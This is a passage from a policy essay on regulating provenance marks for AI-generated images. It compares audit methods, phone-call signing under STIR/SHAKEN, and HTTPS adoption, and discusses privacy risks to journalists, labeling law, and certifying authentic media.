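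The margin also matters for fines. If the law required platforms to label 90% of marked files, a platform that labeled exactly 90% would score below 90% in nearly half of all months. A regulator that acted only on scores below 88% would wrongly accuse such a platform less than 2% of the time.

In practice, files of the same type tend to pass or fail together. Software that can't read one of Google's manifests will probably fail on all those of the same type. If the 1,000 files came from 20 combinations of generator and format, with 50 files each, and each group passed or failed as a whole, the test would be closer to a sample of 20. The margin of error for combinations the regulator hadn't tested would be about 22 points instead of 3. It is therefore better to test many combinations with a few files each, and to publish the result for each combination as well as the total.

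The regulator should also upload genuine, unmarked photographs, or a platform could get a perfect score by labeling everything as AI-generated. Even if none of 1,000 such photographs is labeled, the true rate of false labels could be as high as about 0.4%.

A platform might try to recognize the regulator's test accounts and treat them better than others. Varying the accounts and phones would make this harder. The test pictures should be harmless, such as an invented street or a bowl of fruit, because a regulator shouldn't spread convincing fakes of real events to test whether they get labeled.

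The audit can't measure deliberate removal, because the regulator uploads files with their marks intact. A forger may erase the mark before posting or use a generator that never writes one. A platform could therefore label all 1,000 test files and still miss most of the harmful fakes that people post. To measure removal, the regulator would have to give independent testers a budget and a fixed amount of time, ask them to erase the marks from a separate set of files, and record how many marks survived and how much the attempts degraded the pictures.

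### Signed phone calls

American phone companies already sign calls in much the same way that AI companies sign pictures. Scammers often make a false number appear on the recipient's screen, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires phone companies to use a signing system called STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based networks. The largest companies had to comply by mid-2021. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the process.

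1. The caller's phone company signs data that include the calling number and a grade of A, B or C. An A means that the company vouches for both the customer and the customer's right to use that number.
2. The signature travels with the call through any other companies on the route.
3. The recipient's phone company verifies the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to block or label the call.

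Five years after that deadline, many calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls reached the recipient's phone company with a signature, the highest share it has recorded. TransNexus sells software for the system and gets its data from hundreds of phone companies. Five months earlier the share was 42.7%, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026), which attributes the lost signatures to older links on a call's route. Those links can't carry the signature, so one is enough to lose it.

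The losses are concentrated among smaller companies. TNS (2026), another vendor, found that 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. Some of the loss may be deliberate. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some providers choose the older links to hide that they signed a call, but it offers no proof.

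A signature is also only as reliable as the company that signs. In August 2026, 1.6% of calls graded A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of those graded C, so the grades carry some information. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for each grade, an end to some exemptions, and closer checks by phone companies on the firms that send them calls.

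A duty to preserve marks would have to cover delivery networks and publishing systems as well as the big platforms. Otherwise, those networks and systems could drop the marks before a picture reached a platform. C2PA would also need to remove signers who repeatedly make false statements, as the FCC wants to cut off phone companies that enable illegal calls.

The FCC lets phone companies accept calls only from companies listed in an official database. No regulator of pictures has such a tool. A platform gets its pictures from millions of ordinary people and could hardly refuse every unmarked file.

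### Encrypted web connections

Encrypted web connections (HTTPS) became nearly universal without a general law requiring them. To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, which site owners once usually had to buy and install by hand. Cloudflare began including encryption in its free plan in 2014. In late 2015 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates that software could renew automatically.

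Browsers then made the lack of encryption visible. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began showing "Not secure" beside unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. Let's Encrypt reported that HTTPS rose from about 58% of page loads in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. The figures don't show how much of the rise came from the warnings, from free certificates, or from Google Search's slight preference for encrypted sites, which began in 2014.

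The lesson about cost from web encryption applies well to marking. Free signing certificates with automatic renewal would help small AI companies and camera makers, and delivery networks could re-sign pictures for every customer, much as Cloudflare provided encryption for its customers. Browsers could let people open a manifest with a right-click, without an extension. App stores could offer developers a standard marking library as well as testing their apps.

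Browser warnings about unencrypted sites are harder to copy for pictures. A site's owner could remove the warning in an afternoon by adding encryption, but nobody can add a trustworthy capture record to a photograph from 2015. A browser that warned about every unmarked picture would mostly flag legitimate ones. Warning about a manifest that fails validation would make more sense, though the browser would have to explain that ordinary compression can also cause the failure.

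People also misread the browser padlock that marked HTTPS sites. It meant that the connection was encrypted, but fraudulent sites could get certificates too. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant, and Chrome replaced the icon in 2023. People would probably misread a "verified" badge on a photograph in the same way, since a valid manifest doesn't make the caption true.

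### Anonymous sources and journalists

The most serious objection to mandatory marks is that they could expose people who need to stay anonymous. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a scenario from a July 2026 report by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker gives her name when she installs C2PA-enabled editing software, which by default attaches her account details to every file she exports. She later films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organize, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

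According to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), this is one of seven such scenarios in the report, which about 30 experts reviewed. Leaving out the photographer's name wouldn't always be enough, because somebody who collected their manifests over several months could work out their movements from the times, places and device numbers. People who look up a manifest may also leave a record of what they checked.

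C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* replies that the standard requires no sensitive information and allows anonymous signing and the removal of private details. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, considers a photographer who documents human rights abuses and wants to show only that she works for a particular news agency. The agency would rather not be able to identify her from the signature, because a court or government might force it to name her. Paquin describes signing methods that range from pseudonymous to fully anonymous.

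These methods help only if the software uses them. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that some kinds of assertion can't be redacted and that, according to C2PA's own assessment of harms, redacted information may remain accessible in some cases. The filmmaker's software had a setting that would have protected her, but she didn't know it existed.

A marking law could reduce the danger considerably by forbidding software to add a person's identity unless that person chooses to include it each time. To mark an AI image, a company has to name itself and its system, but not the user. A unique identifier in the mark could still lead back to an account if the company kept records linking the two, so the law should limit how long the company may keep those records and who may see them.

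No technical fix can stop a government from using provenance data to identify journalists. WITNESS points out that a state could require registered identities in Content Credentials without any change to the standard. A democratic country can ban this at home, but other governments would still have the technology. WITNESS still calls provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust" and asks for safeguards rather than an end to marking. That seems right for AI images, which can be marked without identifying anyone, but signing should stay optional for photographs from conflict zones.

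### Stigma, compelled speech and small services

Labels can also harm people who use AI for good reasons. Masnick mentions people writing in a second language and some disabled people, whose work would get the same "some AI was used" notice as fraudulent content. A platform can reduce the problem by stating what the AI did, such as "background extended with AI". It also has to decide whether a label should describe how content was made or warn of its potential harm. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds, and a provenance mark can support only labels about how content was made.

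More detailed labels won't solve the problem for text, because a statistical watermark can't show whether AI wrote an essay or only translated it. Schools and employers therefore shouldn't punish anyone based on a match alone.

In the United States, companies could argue that a labeling duty unconstitutionally forces them to speak. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a notice about state-funded services, including abortion, that California required licensed clinics to post.

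A duty to label posts with only the source type given in the file's manifest would be easier to defend in court than a duty to call them "deceptive". Tech Policy Press' *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* describes the court record of election deepfake laws as "hit-or-miss", which is a good reason for lawmakers to prefer neutral wording.

Small services would find the duties harder to meet than large ones. A forum run by two people can't maintain decoders for several watermarks. Exempting it seems fair, but the phone figures show the risk of letting small companies lag behind, since callers with something to hide can use those companies. One solution is to make the suppliers of image software and delivery networks responsible for preserving marks, so that the forum preserves them by default. Reading watermarks could remain a duty for large platforms only.

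*Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, opposes mandates and proposes voluntary labels for all online content, whether made by people or AI, using standards such as C2PA. Covering all content is a good idea because it would make real photographs easier to verify. Relying on goodwill is less convincing after Do Not Track and two decades of platforms removing photo metadata they could have kept.

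### Promising too much

Rules can backfire if people expect too much from them. *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the research organization RAND that Rubinlake cites, warns against overstating what provenance systems can do for security.

The warning applies to laws as well as products, including California's, which demands near-permanent marks. *AI Watermarking* is about this gap between policy and technology. A more realistic law would set a minimum survival rate for marks on ordinary uploads, which a regulator can test, and make no promises about determined forgers.

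Marking AI-generated content is worthwhile even if its benefits have been oversold. Marks that miss some AI-generated pictures are still useful, provided that nobody treats a missing mark as proof that a picture is real. The danger is that an interface or a politician will encourage people to do so.

### Certifying real pictures instead

An alternative strategy is to certify authentic media from trusted sources and accept that most fakes will be unmarked. This approach predates AI labeling. According to Young and colleagues, Microsoft's early prototype was meant to certify news reports and videos, and disclosing AI use came later.

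Signing authentic pictures has a big advantage over marking fakes, because the person who makes the picture wants the mark to survive. A forger gains nothing by deleting a news agency's signature from a photograph, since that only leaves an unsigned picture. To deceive anyone who checks, the forger has to obtain a trusted key or trick a signing device, as happened with a Nikon camera, which is usually harder than erasing a watermark.

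In October 2026 the UK government's communications service announced a trial of C2PA records on some of its own content. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, written with its British counterpart, presents provenance as a way for organizations to keep a verifiable history of what they publish. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), uses the experience of Ukraine's public broadcaster to argue that C2PA's role is shifting from spotting fakes to proving that footage is authentic.

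Enforcement should work best where the recipient can refuse unsigned pictures. *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (Ibrahim, 2026) argues that AI systems should judge matters such as car insurance claims only from verified images. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells this technology, but car insurance is a good example. An insurer can tell customers to photograph the damage in its own app, which signs the picture and sends it to the insurer without passing it through another platform. The insurer also has a reason to check the signature, because it loses money if it accepts a fake.

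A social media feed has none of these advantages. Much of the most important footage comes from bystanders whose phones don't sign anything, and viewers can't send it back. If people learned to trust only certified sources, governments and large broadcasters would gain credibility at the expense of witnesses. Certification could also create false confidence in content marked as genuine, as *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* (Ziv, 2026) warns, and the faults Golaszewski and colleagues found in C2PA make that a real possibility.

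The two strategies compete less than they seem to, because a duty on platforms to preserve and display manifests would serve both. A news agency's manifest disappears on upload for the same reasons as an image generator's. If regulators could enforce only one item in the table at the start of this section, preservation would be a strong candidate.

### Out of reach

Some fakes would carry no mark even if every large company obeyed every rule. *Beyond Watermarks*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that some open models will lack watermarks whatever the law requires. Free removal software and foreign services that ignore the rules are just as hard to regulate.

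Private messages are a partial exception. A messaging service's servers can't inspect pictures in end-to-end encrypted messages, but the app on the recipient's phone can look for a mark after decrypting them. It could show a label without reporting anything to the company. This would identify an AI image that a relative forwards in good faith, but not one whose mark somebody had removed.

Marking AI-generated content does not protect people from genuine photographs with false captions. A photograph of a flood in one country can carry a valid manifest from the camera and still mislead people if the caption places it in another. If the manifest includes the date and place, a careful viewer can detect the false caption, but the photographer may have had good reasons to leave them out.
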